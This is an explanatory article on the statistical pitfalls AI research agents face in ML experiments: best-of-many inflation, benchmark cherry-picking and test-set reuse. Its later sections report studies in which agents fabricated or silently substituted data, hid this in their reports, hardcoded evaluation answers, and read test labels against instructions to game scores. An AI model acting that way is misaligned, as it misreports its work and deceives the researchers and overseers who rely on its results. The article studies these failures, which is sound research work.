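# Methodological choices AI agents make in machine-learning experiments, and which of them need human approval

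## How an AI agent runs a machine-learning experiment, and where it has to choose

An AI research agent is a language-model system that proposes, codes, runs and judges experiments with little or no human input between steps. A machine-learning experiment is a program whose result is usually a number, so an agent can run hundreds in a row. It reaches choice points, which are steps where more than one option is defensible and the choice can change the result. For example, it may have to choose which data to test on, or how much to tune the method that a new one is compared with. A series of reasonable-looking choices can make a useless method look good. Anyone who uses an agent therefore has to decide which choices require sign-off, meaning that a human must approve them before the agent continues.

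### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and has 10,000 reviews that people have labelled. The model learns from 8,000 of them, the training set, by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs match the labels. Because a model can memorise its training data, the company's engineer compares candidate models on the validation set, 1,000 reviews not used in training. The engineer keeps the last 1,000, the test set, for a final estimate of performance and should not use them to choose the model.

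The engineer chooses some settings that the model does not learn, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each correction. A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations, or the amount of compute, used to find good settings for it. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed gives a slightly different model and a slightly different score.

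The company presumably already has some way of sorting its reviews. That method is the baseline, which a new method must beat. If other teams compare their methods using the same reviews, task and scoring rule, together these make up a benchmark.

All these scores are noisy. A model that would get 90% of all reviews right will rarely get exactly 900 of 1,000 right. The standard deviation of its accuracy on 1,000 random reviews is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so a half-point difference between two validation scores is weak evidence that one model is better.

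### One loop, step by step

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026, is a very simple loop in which an agent tries to improve a small language model. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody edits it. The second is the training script, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the human writes.

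The agent reads the script, changes it, and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then checks one number, the validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it reverts the script and tries something else. Because every run lasts five minutes, the user can compare models of different sizes, but not results from different hardware. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 while the user sleeps.

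Single edits are small, but their effects add up. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of loops built on autoresearch, describes an agent that changed one setting of the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) from 0.95 to 0.97 at iteration 14 and swapped one kind of normalisation layer for another at iteration 27. VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run, it tried about 700 changes in two days, of which about 20 were improvements that also worked on larger models. Together, those improvements cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

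Five choice points lie on this loop.

| Step | What happens in autoresearch | Choice point |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Karpathy fixes the data and the metric in a file the agent must not edit | Which benchmark to use, and whether to change it later |
| Edit | The agent works only on new versions of the script; the starting version stays as it was | How much tuning the baseline gets |
| Train | Each version normally runs once | How many seeds to run, and which results to report |
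| Score | Every version faces the same validation data | How often to reuse validation or test data |
| Repeat | The agent moves on to the next edit | When to stop |

Karpathy did not let the agent choose the benchmark. The other choices remain at least partly open. An autoresearch agent has tried a new seed as one of its edits, and a user asked Karpathy early on whether running so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set.

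Other systems give the agent more freedom. *Athanor* (2026) is a system for research on post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. In one published trace, an event in the training log wakes the agent in hour 12. The agent compares the model's validation answers before training with those at step 25, then writes a new procedure for generating the training answers. In the same turn, it removes all logic puzzles of more than 16 cells from the training data and stops a job that had run for 2 hours and 40 minutes. It makes these decisions partly because of what it saw in the validation answers. In autoresearch, each of them would be a separate experiment or something the agent could not do.

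### The best of many looks better than it is

If ten versions of the review sorter are each right on 90% of reviews in the long run, their scores on 1,000 validation reviews will still scatter around 90%, and an agent that keeps the top scorer will keep the version whose score chance raised the most. If the measurement errors are independent and roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the top scorer among k equally good candidates will on average score c_k × σ above its true level, where c_k is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. c_k has no simple formula for general k, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values from numerical integration. The two right-hand columns apply them to the review sorter.

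| Candidates (k) | c_k | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |

The last column is usually closer to what happens in practice. All the candidates are scored on the same reviews, so if those happen to be easy, every score rises and no candidate gains an advantage. Only errors that the candidates don't share can affect which one wins. If every pair of candidates' errors has correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks to c_k × σ × √(1 − ρ), which at ρ = 0.75 is half of what it would be with uncorrelated errors.

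Real candidates are seldom exactly equal. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out the general case for loops that keep a change if it scores better. If s is the spread of true quality among the candidates and e is the unshared noise, the winner's score is expected to exceed its true quality by c_k × e² / √(s² + e²). When s is 0, this is the rule above. When s equals e, half of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. Keeping only changes that score better also adds a bias, even with a single candidate. For example, if a change does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the loop will usually reject it. When the loop does accept it, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the log records a gain of about half a standard deviation instead of the true loss of one.

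Hu and Tang also checked the theory against loops in which Qwen models (open-weight language models from Alibaba) rewrote their own instructions. They scored the accepted versions on 600 items that the loop never used. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the gain on those 600 items by 9.1 points when the loop selected on 16 items, by 3.2 points with 64 and by 0.1 with 256. The theory implied 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. It matched the results well on average but missed by four to six points in some individual settings. By the end of whole runs, the inflation (a selected model's score on the data used to select it minus its score on fresh data) was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 with 256.

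Autoresearch fits the same description, because the score of the version it has kept is always the best so far. For 126 equally good versions, c_k is 2.59, so luck alone could explain the overnight fall of 0.0282 only if the unshared noise between five-minute runs had a standard deviation of about 0.011. Rerunning the unchanged script a few times would show whether the noise is close to that size. The evidence that the gains were real is better for the two-day run, because they carried over to a larger model. That test is close to a confirmation run, which is a new run on data or seeds not used in selection.

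A program that beats a benchmark on the data used to find it can lose to that benchmark on fresh data, as happened in one economics study. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had an agent search for better ways to combine experts' forecasts of euro-area growth, running 661 experiments across three separate searches. On the data used for the search, the three winning programs had errors 14%, 49% and 19% below those of a simple average of the forecasts. After the search ended, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each winner on it once. The first two still beat the simple average, by 5% and 19%, but the third did 9% worse. Choosing the winners by their scores on the search data may not explain the whole drop, since the later years included the pandemic, but the third program also lost to the simple average with 2020 left out.

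### What differs from a human researcher

Human researchers also pick the best of many attempts, and the statistics are the same whoever does the picking. One difference with agents is the number of attempts, k. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 agent runs. On one benchmark, which gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model, 91 runs launched 6,115 experiments, or about 67 each.

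An agent also searches more widely. As Shin points out, a conventional search over specifications chooses from options that someone listed in advance, whereas an agent can write any code that turns the inputs into predictions. Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the search for good models and settings. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his reply that the older architecture searches were far weaker, since autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. That is a fair defence of the method's power, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand what the agent might try.

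Trials have also become fast and cheap. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyse survey and health data, each fitting 100 statistical models before choosing one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Vaccaro (2026) warns in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that when another attempt costs almost nothing and no norm requires anyone to report it, researchers can easily exploit their freedom to choose, and readers can hardly detect it. That paper is about behavioural experiments on AI agents, but the same concern applies to experiments that agents run.

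Usually nobody watches the agent while it runs. Karpathy tells users to disable all permissions before they start the agent, and the prompt in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), another loop of this type, includes the instruction "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". Reading the final report afterwards is a weak substitute. The agents whose analyses Miao and colleagues collected reached opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 137 of the 160 analyses passed a methodological review by another AI system. In a sample of 40, there were 31 in which most human reviewers found no major error.

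Agents are in one respect easier to check than people. Shi and colleagues call them the first researchers whose whole working process is on record, because the log keeps every command and result. But somebody has to read the log, and agents do not reliably interpret their own results. Where the benchmark logged the true outcome of each experiment, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed on a training-speed task were real, and 29% on a chip-design task. On the speed task, the loss varied more between repeated runs of one configuration than it did after most changes to the configuration, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments on that task built on an improvement that had not happened.

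### Defensible, careless and dishonest choices

Suppose an agent trains the review sorter with five seeds and reports the highest score. The same training commands could be part of a defensible, careless or dishonest experiment. The choice is defensible if the plan was to deploy the best of the five, and the report gives all five scores and a fresh test result for the winner. It is careless if the agent mistook the highest score for the method's usual performance. It is dishonest if the agent noticed that the other four runs showed no gain and presented the best run as typical.

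Even with a full record, a reader may not be able to tell whether an agent's prior belief influenced a choice. Miao and colleagues gave some agents a belief that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others the opposite belief, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Two agents got nearly the same small negative estimate. One treated it as a finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries were responsible and adjusted for them. A statistician could defend either step. Yet over many such steps the two groups' analyses diverged, even on data in which the researchers had randomly scrambled the link between immigration and attitudes.

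*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which two coding agents ran the same loop to find which Quran verses appear in a noisy transcript. Claude Code wrote general code and stopped early in all three of its runs. Codex reached an error score about ten times lower, largely by writing the answers to individual evaluation rows into the program (19 to 41 verse numbers per run). This might have been cheating or a literal reading of an instruction to lower the score. The memorising stopped in a second study, in which the researchers added held-out data, told the agents about it and made other changes to the set-up.

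*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, argues that an agent that tries many tests, metrics or seeds and reports the one that clears a threshold is p-hacking "whether or not it represents the act to itself". The agent's intent doesn't change how much the result misleads a reader, but it matters to whoever supervises the agent. A careless agent will usually leave an accurate log from which a person or a program can count the attempts, while a dishonest one may also misdescribe what it did. A supervisor can check, without guessing at motives, whether the agent fixed its selection rule before it saw the scores and whether its report gives the number of attempts.

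## Choosing the benchmarks and changing them later

Even when an agent fixes its selection rule in advance, its supervisor still needs to know what it tested on. Karpathy settled this for autoresearch by locking the data and the metric. According to *AgentExpt* (2025), which describes a system that recommends datasets and baselines, most research agents work with datasets that someone else has chosen, so researchers have studied automated benchmark choice little. An agent with a broader task, such as "show that this training method works better", has to choose its own benchmarks.

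An agent can do three things with benchmarks that are easy to confuse. It can choose them before it has any results, as every experimenter must. It can replace one after seeing results, which may be right or wrong depending on the reason. Or it can name one benchmark in its report and test on something else, such as a subset or a dataset it made up, which misleads the reader whatever the motive.

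### Which benchmarks fit a claim

A set of benchmarks fits a claim if it varies in the same ways as the tasks the claim covers. If the film-review company only wants to know whether a new sorter works better on its own reviews, 1,000 recent reviews are a good test. If its engineer wants to publish a better way of training text classifiers in general, readers will also want to see results on other languages, longer texts and smaller training sets. An agent can fix a mismatch by adding benchmarks or by narrowing the claim. Narrowing the claim takes no compute, but it makes the report less impressive.

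A standard benchmark may still be unsuitable. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) discusses GLUE, a set of eight language tasks that became the usual test of general language understanding. Seven of the eight require the model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favours models that can read them together. Reviewers kept asking for GLUE results despite this. An agent that learns from the literature which benchmarks to use will probably pick up such habits. AgentExpt, for example, draws its recommendations from 108,825 accepted papers. Still, a standard set has the advantage that nobody assembled it to suit the new method.

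It can also be hard to guess which kinds of variety matter. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods that learn to control robots, simulated bodies and game characters from recorded behaviour. It sorted 57 of its datasets by who or what had produced the recordings: people, scripts, trained programs or some mixture. The ranking of methods on one kind of recording was a poor guide to the ranking on another. The average agreement between rankings was about 0.17 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, compared with 0.26 for random groups of datasets of the same sizes. To support a claim about learning from recorded behaviour in general, an agent therefore needs to test on several kinds of recording, however many datasets of one kind it has run.

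### How the choice of tasks decides the winner

Suppose an agent tries a new method on 20 benchmarks. The method is no better than the baseline on average, and the measured differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. Over all 20, the average difference will be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.22 points. If the agent reports only the best four, the expected gains are 1.87, 1.41, 1.13 and 0.92 points, an average of about 1.3. A reader who believes the agent picked those four in advance will calculate a standard error of 0.5 points, and the gain will seem real because it is more than two and a half times that size.

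An agent can end up reporting the four benchmarks that most favor its method without ever deciding to. Suppose it picks four benchmarks at random and runs its method on them. It then tries a fifth, swaps it for the weakest of the four if the method looks better on it, and repeats this with other benchmarks.

| Benchmarks tried | Expected average gain on the four kept |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 points |
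| 5 | 0.3 points |
| 8 | 0.7 points |
| 12 | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points |

The agent may give a sensible-sounding explanation each time it replaces a benchmark. But after going through all 20, it ends up with the same four benchmarks it would have picked by sorting the results.

If the 1-point spread is all measurement noise, a confirmation run on the same four benchmarks will expose the mistake, because the gain should fall to about zero. But if the method is really better on some tasks and worse on others, the gain on the chosen four will persist however many new seeds and test items the agent uses. The gain is then a true result about four tasks, but the agent misleads readers by presenting it as a result about the whole field. Readers can correct that impression only if they see the other 16 results.

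*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series, shows with real data how picking datasets can make a bad method look good. It tests a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest in the ordinary way. The method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets picked for the demonstration, but it was plainly a bad idea on the full collection. The paper also points out that an outsider has almost no way of knowing whether a researcher chose a subset before or after computing the results.

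The trick also works for serious methods. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on many subsets of a pool of standard datasets. Selecting the right four datasets, a typical number for papers in that field, could make 46% of the methods look best and put 77% in the top three. Informer and TCN each ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but each could still rank first overall on some selection of five. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

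The choice of tasks can affect which method looks best even when nobody picks tasks to favour a particular method. Dehghani and colleagues coined the phrase "benchmark lottery" for the way a method's reputation depends on which tasks its field happens to use. They took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and recomputed the ranking for every combination of tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, there were six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes. On an image benchmark with three families of tasks, each family had a different winner.

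Omi and colleagues have since measured how quickly the problem shrinks as the set grows. When they drew 10 of their 57 datasets at random, a method other than the overall winner came first 24.7% of the time. The rate fell to 20.8% with 15 datasets, 15.5% with 20, and about 10% with 25. They then searched 8,000 random subsets and found, for each of three methods, a set of 10 or 12 datasets on which that method clearly came first. An influential earlier paper in the field had used 12 datasets. Using a respectable number of benchmarks is therefore not evidence that the researcher or agent chose them fairly.

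### Good reasons for a swap, and convenient ones

Sometimes an agent should change its benchmarks after it has started. The data may be broken. The model may have already seen the test items in training (contamination), so a high score may reflect memorization. Scores may be so close to the maximum that no method can show an improvement. Or running the full benchmark may cost more than the project can afford.

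An agent that simply dislikes a result could give the same four reasons for swapping benchmarks. A justified swap differs mostly in that the evidence for it doesn't depend on how the new method performed.

| Reason | Evidence that supports the swap | Sign that the reason is merely convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data | Errors that a person can inspect, after an equally careful check of every benchmark | The agent looked for errors only where its method lost |
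| Contamination | Test items found in the training data, or a large drop on newly written items | The agent kept other benchmarks with the same problem |
| Score near the ceiling | The baseline and other methods are also close to the maximum | Only the new method has stopped improving |
| Cost | Measured running times and a budget set beforehand | The benchmarks dropped were no dearer than those kept |

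Broken data is probably the hardest of these to judge, because the complaint is so often true. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Northcutt and colleagues (2021), who found wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, including 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models with similar scores. But if most benchmarks contain errors, an agent that looks for them after a disappointing result will nearly always find some. Suppose the new review sorter loses on a public benchmark, and the agent checks the sorter's 50 mistakes and finds that five of the labels are wrong. These errors are real, but the agent has not checked the items on which the sorter agreed with a wrong label, or any of the benchmarks on which the sorter won. A fairer repair would be to check a random sample of items from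 every benchmark, correct the labels and rescore both methods.

When a baseline scores near the ceiling, a benchmark leaves little room to measure improvement. If the baseline gets 99% of 1,000 items right, no method can beat it by more than one point, and the standard deviation of a single score is 0.3 points. Wrong labels in the test set lower the practical ceiling further. Fields often retire benchmarks for this reason. After models matched human scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, researchers gradually lost interest in the last fractions of a point, and a harder second version appeared.

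Experimenters can sometimes use scores to decide which benchmarks to drop. Omi and colleagues, for example, left out datasets that every method they tested could solve easily. The rule is fair because it treats all the methods alike. A rule that dropped every dataset on which one particular method failed to improve would be worthless, even though it would use the same scores.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) describes a defensible way to reduce the cost of benchmarking, which is to search for a small group of datasets that ranks existing models in nearly the same order as the full pool does. The search excludes the new method being tested, so that method's results cannot influence which datasets are chosen. It is less certain how well the small group will rank an unusual new method, because the search uses only existing ones.

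Whenever an agent switches benchmarks, for whatever reason, it should rerun the baseline on the new benchmark and keep the old result in the report. Readers will accept a good reason for the switch even when they can see the unfavourable result.

### What two agents did with 20 benchmarks

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how two open-source agent systems choose benchmarks when only the researchers know how difficult each one is. Agent Laboratory carries out research ideas, with or without human feedback at each stage. The AI Scientist v2 goes from idea to finished paper by itself, and had already produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

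An agent may prefer a benchmark because it is popular or because the underlying language model has memorised it. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues invented a task that uses sequences of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each sequence as accepted or rejected. The rule joins several conditions with "and". For example, the sequence must contain exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol must be red. Other conditions concern the order of two shapes, or whether the number of squares is even. The program under test must learn to predict the labels from labelled sequences.

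Luo and colleagues built 20 benchmarks of this kind, each harder than the one before in exactly one respect: a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer sequences. Each had 2,000 training items, 500 validation items and 1,000 test items. The agents had to choose four from a list whose order changed on every run. They saw only a random five-letter code for each benchmark and, in some runs, a "prior best" accuracy, which the researchers had made up and set higher for the easier benchmarks. The researchers ran each system 1,000 times with these scores and 1,000 times without.

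Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs with prior scores in which it made a choice, whereas an agent choosing at random would do so about once in 4,845 runs. Without prior scores, the figure was 79.6%. This did no harm in the experiment because the list was shuffled, which made the first four a random sample. In practice, people sort lists by name, age or popularity, so if an agent took the first four, whoever wrote the list would in effect be choosing the benchmarks.

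Prior scores affected the AI Scientist v2's choices. Its research plans named specific benchmarks in 350 of 1,000 cases with prior scores and in 308 of 1,000 without. The table gives the share of choices at each difficulty level. If the system had no preference, each share would be about 20%.

| Hidden difficulty | Prior scores shown | Prior scores not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
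| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The right-hand column is consistent with chance, but the middle one is not. It is less clear how to interpret the preference. The agents had instructions to justify their choice partly by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to asking for a favourable set. If the wording was the same in both conditions, it can't fully explain the preference, but it may have encouraged the system to treat a high prior score as a sign of a good match. Easy benchmarks produce high absolute accuracy and hide how the method performs on hard rules, but they don't make it easier to beat the prior best, because a high prior score leaves less room for improvement.

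Neither system could have picked benchmarks by its own results, because Luo and colleagues stopped Agent Laboratory after it had prepared the data and never ran The AI Scientist v2's plans. The experiment is therefore evidence about agents choosing benchmarks carelessly before running experiments, but it doesn't estimate how often they replace a benchmark because their method lost on it.

Luo and colleagues also tested how agents choose a scoring rule, which is part of the benchmark. The agents had two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to those with many colours. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that one measure gave a lower score than the other. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the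 colour measure came first, the system usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted its own. The researchers found no sign that either system was choosing measures to get better results, but readers could not have compared those 16 runs with earlier work.

### Undisclosed subsets and home-made data

Luo and colleagues found the quiet kind of substitution while testing whether the agents would use test data during training. They took one large benchmark of the same type, with 10,000 test items, and flipped the labels on 20% or 30% of the items without telling the agents. Sometimes they flipped labels throughout the data, and sometimes only in the validation and test sets. Even a program that has worked out the hidden rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so a test accuracy much above 80% with 20% flipped, or 70% with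 30% flipped, means that something has gone wrong.

Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. A score on a subset can exceed the ceiling by luck. If the subset had 500 items, for instance, a program that applied the correct rule would score 71% or more about one time in three. In another run, which stayed below the ceiling, the system had generated its own dataset. In its logs, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. It did not mention the subset in the first run's paper or the generated dataset in the second's.

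The AI Scientist v2 subsampled the data or invented new data in five of its 20 runs. Flipped labels in the original data limited accuracy to 80% or 70%, but three of the five runs reported 100% and one reported 97.5%, presumably because the invented data had no flipped labels. Some of the resulting papers did not disclose the change.

Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data in this experiment. Kasirzadeh (2025) says the opposite in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, and the accompanying summary repeats the claim. The paper is more reliable because it reports all 40 runs and explains the scores that exceeded the ceiling. Kasirzadeh may have confused this experiment with another in the same study, in which the systems did let test scores influence which result they reported.

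Both systems are old by the field's standards, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model whose abilities were already modest in September 2025, and both systems depend on a fixed sequence of steps that newer agents don't use.

### Tests of newer agents

The closest thing to a repeat is *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which gave 33 tasks to seven models from early 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the model chooses four coded benchmarks out of 20, and two others involve a similar choice in linguistics and medical imaging. Only one of these 21 runs failed. That is encouraging, but the test was lenient. In the coded task, a run failed on its choice of benchmarks only if the model took the easiest or largest ones without acknowledging the question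 of whether they were representative. An agent could take the four easiest, add a sentence about diversity, and pass. The experiment also had only one run for each model and task, too few to detect a moderate preference like the one in The AI Scientist v2. Even if the 21 runs are treated as independent, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20%.

*MLR-Bench* (2025) examined ten machine-learning projects by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that in eight of them the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Typically the agent had failed to get the experiment to run and had simulated an outcome instead. It did this even when the instructions told it not to fabricate results.

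Newer agents differ widely in how accurately they report their results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 39 papers each, then compared every paper with the files behind it. Reported results did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex's usual weakness was testing a single model on a single small dataset, though it often openly presented the work as a pilot study. Readers can see that limitation in the paper and discount the result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in agents' papers, cites similar findings by Kim and colleagues (2026), who traced most of 114 integrity failures to work the agent had never done or to figures that contradicted its own records.

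In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the data file contained column headings but no data, and all seven models made up data for it. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, then ranked four nonexistent machines by how urgently they needed maintenance. The standard instructions in these tests forbade the agent to stop, ask questions or give up because of missing data, much like the order never to pause in the Agentic-imodels prompt. To test whether these instructions contributed to the fabrication, the researchers ran three missing-data tasks three times with them and three times without them.

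The agents completed the task with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs with the pressure and 35 of 63 without it. They hid this in 13 runs with the pressure and 2 without it. Telling an agent never to stop seems to make it barely more likely to replace missing data, but much more likely to hide the replacement in its report.

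## Using the same validation or test data many times

When an agent scores many versions on the same items, its best score may be too high even if it kept the same benchmark, ran on the real data and reported every number accurately. Some reuse of a validation set is unavoidable, but a test set loses its purpose as soon as its scores influence a choice.

### How scores leak into the method

Suppose an agent is improving the review sorter and never trains it on the 1,000 validation reviews. One edit makes the sorter ignore exclamation marks. The edit makes no difference to accuracy across all reviews, but on these 1,000 it happens to fix nine mistakes and cause four new ones. The score rises by half a point, so the agent keeps the edit. It then builds the next edit on that script and tests it on the same reviews. After a few hundred rounds, the script contains many choices that suit the validation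 reviews, only some of which also suit other reviews. Information about the validation reviews has entered the script through the agent's decisions to keep or reject edits, even though nobody copied a label.

Suppose the agent tries 100 variants and none is really better than another, because each would get 80% of all reviews right. The standard error on 1,000 reviews is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. By the best-of-many rule, the top variant will score about 3.2 points too high if the variants' errors are independent, and about 1.4 points too high if their correlation is 0.8. Its expected score on 1,000 fresh reviews is still 80%.

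The log of this useless search would show much the same curve as a real search with diminishing returns. The second variant has one chance in two of beating the first, the third has one chance in three of beating both, and so on, so the agent will record about four improvements on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). Nearly half of them will come among the first ten variants.

An agent that combines scores from many attempts can recover far more of the labels than one that only keeps the best attempt. Suppose a program has no information about 1,000 items with yes-or-no labels. It fills in 100 answer sheets at random and gets back the score of each. The best sheet will be right on about 54% of the items. But if the program reverses every sheet that scored below 50% and then takes the majority answer for each item, it will be right on about 60%. With 1,000 sheets, the majority will be right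 on about 79% of these items, but the program's accuracy on new items will still be about 50%. Ordinary experimenters don't work like this, and much of the disagreement about reuse is over how well their habits protect them.

### When an agent can see the test results

Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 used test scores to choose which experiment to report. From each of 20 research projects on the symbol-sequence task, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way before and after this change. For each project, each system chose ten times with the original scores and ten times with the reversed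 scores, for a total of 200 trials per condition.

| Rank on training and validation data | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, inverted | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

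The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment that was worst on training and validation data in 49% of trials with inverted scores, and in none with the original scores. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The systems may differ because The AI Scientist v2 looks at all five experiments together, where a high test score stands out, while Agent Laboratory grades each one separately on a scale from 0 to 1.

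The conflict between validation and test scores was artificial. An experiment that ranks first on validation data and last on test data looks broken, and a careful person would also hesitate to report it. The two scores mostly agree in real projects, so the 49% doesn't estimate how often test scores change the choice there. The 200 trials also come from only 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than 200 trials from separate projects would be. Still, the trials leave little doubt that both systems use test scores when they have them.

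This inflates a result more when the test set is smaller. If an agent picks by test score among five equally good candidates with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the winner's test score will be about half a percentage point too high on 10,000 test items, the number Luo and colleagues used, and about 1.5 points too high on the review sorter's 1,000. The inflation comes from a design fault in both systems, which pass the complete results, including test scores, to the step that selects a candidate. Developers can fix this by withholding the test scores from that step.

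Newer agents usually work in a folder of files, and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how often they use test labels left there. Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, predicted values in synthetic tables. The test file contained its labels, but the instructions allowed agents to use them only by running a scoring script. AI judges then looked for reward hacking, which here means submitting a program whose high public score does not carry over to hidden data.

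The judges found hacking in 57.1% of runs, but that is not the rate at which agents misused test labels, because two of the three tasks had shortcuts in the data themselves. In one, the same entities (such as users or devices) appeared in both the training and the test data, so a program could look up an entity's average in the training data instead of predicting from its features. The hidden data contained only new entities. The judges found hacking in 82.5% of runs on that task, and in 72.5% on the other, where test items had near-copies in the training data. Looking up an entity's average is good practice if the finished program will be used on the same entities, and the agent's basic instructions were only to lower the error. Some of these runs therefore look to me more like a misunderstanding of what the score was for than like cheating.

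The third task is more relevant here. Its labels were random, so an agent could consistently score above 50% only by reading the labels or by exploiting the score, as in the answer-sheet trick. The judges found hacking in 16.3% of these runs, although one judge put it at 11.7% and the other at 21.0%. Prasad and colleagues add that agents "frequently" read the test labels and used them to score candidate models or to search over combinations of models, against the instructions. The judges counted this as hacking only if the leak affected the submitted program, so the 16.3% figure does not measure how often agents used the labels.

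A paragraph warning about leakage and other invalid shortcuts lowered the overall hacking rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. In a small preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues deleted the rules forbidding particular cheats from another benchmark, in which an agent improves a small language model. The agent cheated in four of five runs without the rules, in several of them by training on the test set, and in none of the four runs with the rules. A specific prohibition may work better than a general appeal to validity, but nine runs of different lengths are not enough evidence to establish that.

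### What reuse costs a search

An agent that never sees the test data can still do worse than it could have, because it may submit the wrong version of its program. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 22 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The agents spent 24 hours on each contest, writing and revising programs, and then submitted the program with the best validation score. The best agent built on the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 would have won at least a bronze medal in about 47% of attempts.

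Picking the final program from the same search by test score rather than validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. For two of the four agents, this gained as much as using test scores to guide the whole search, and for the other two it gained more than 60% as much. So the searches had found better programs than the ones the agents submitted. In one agent's runs, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising all day, while the true rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

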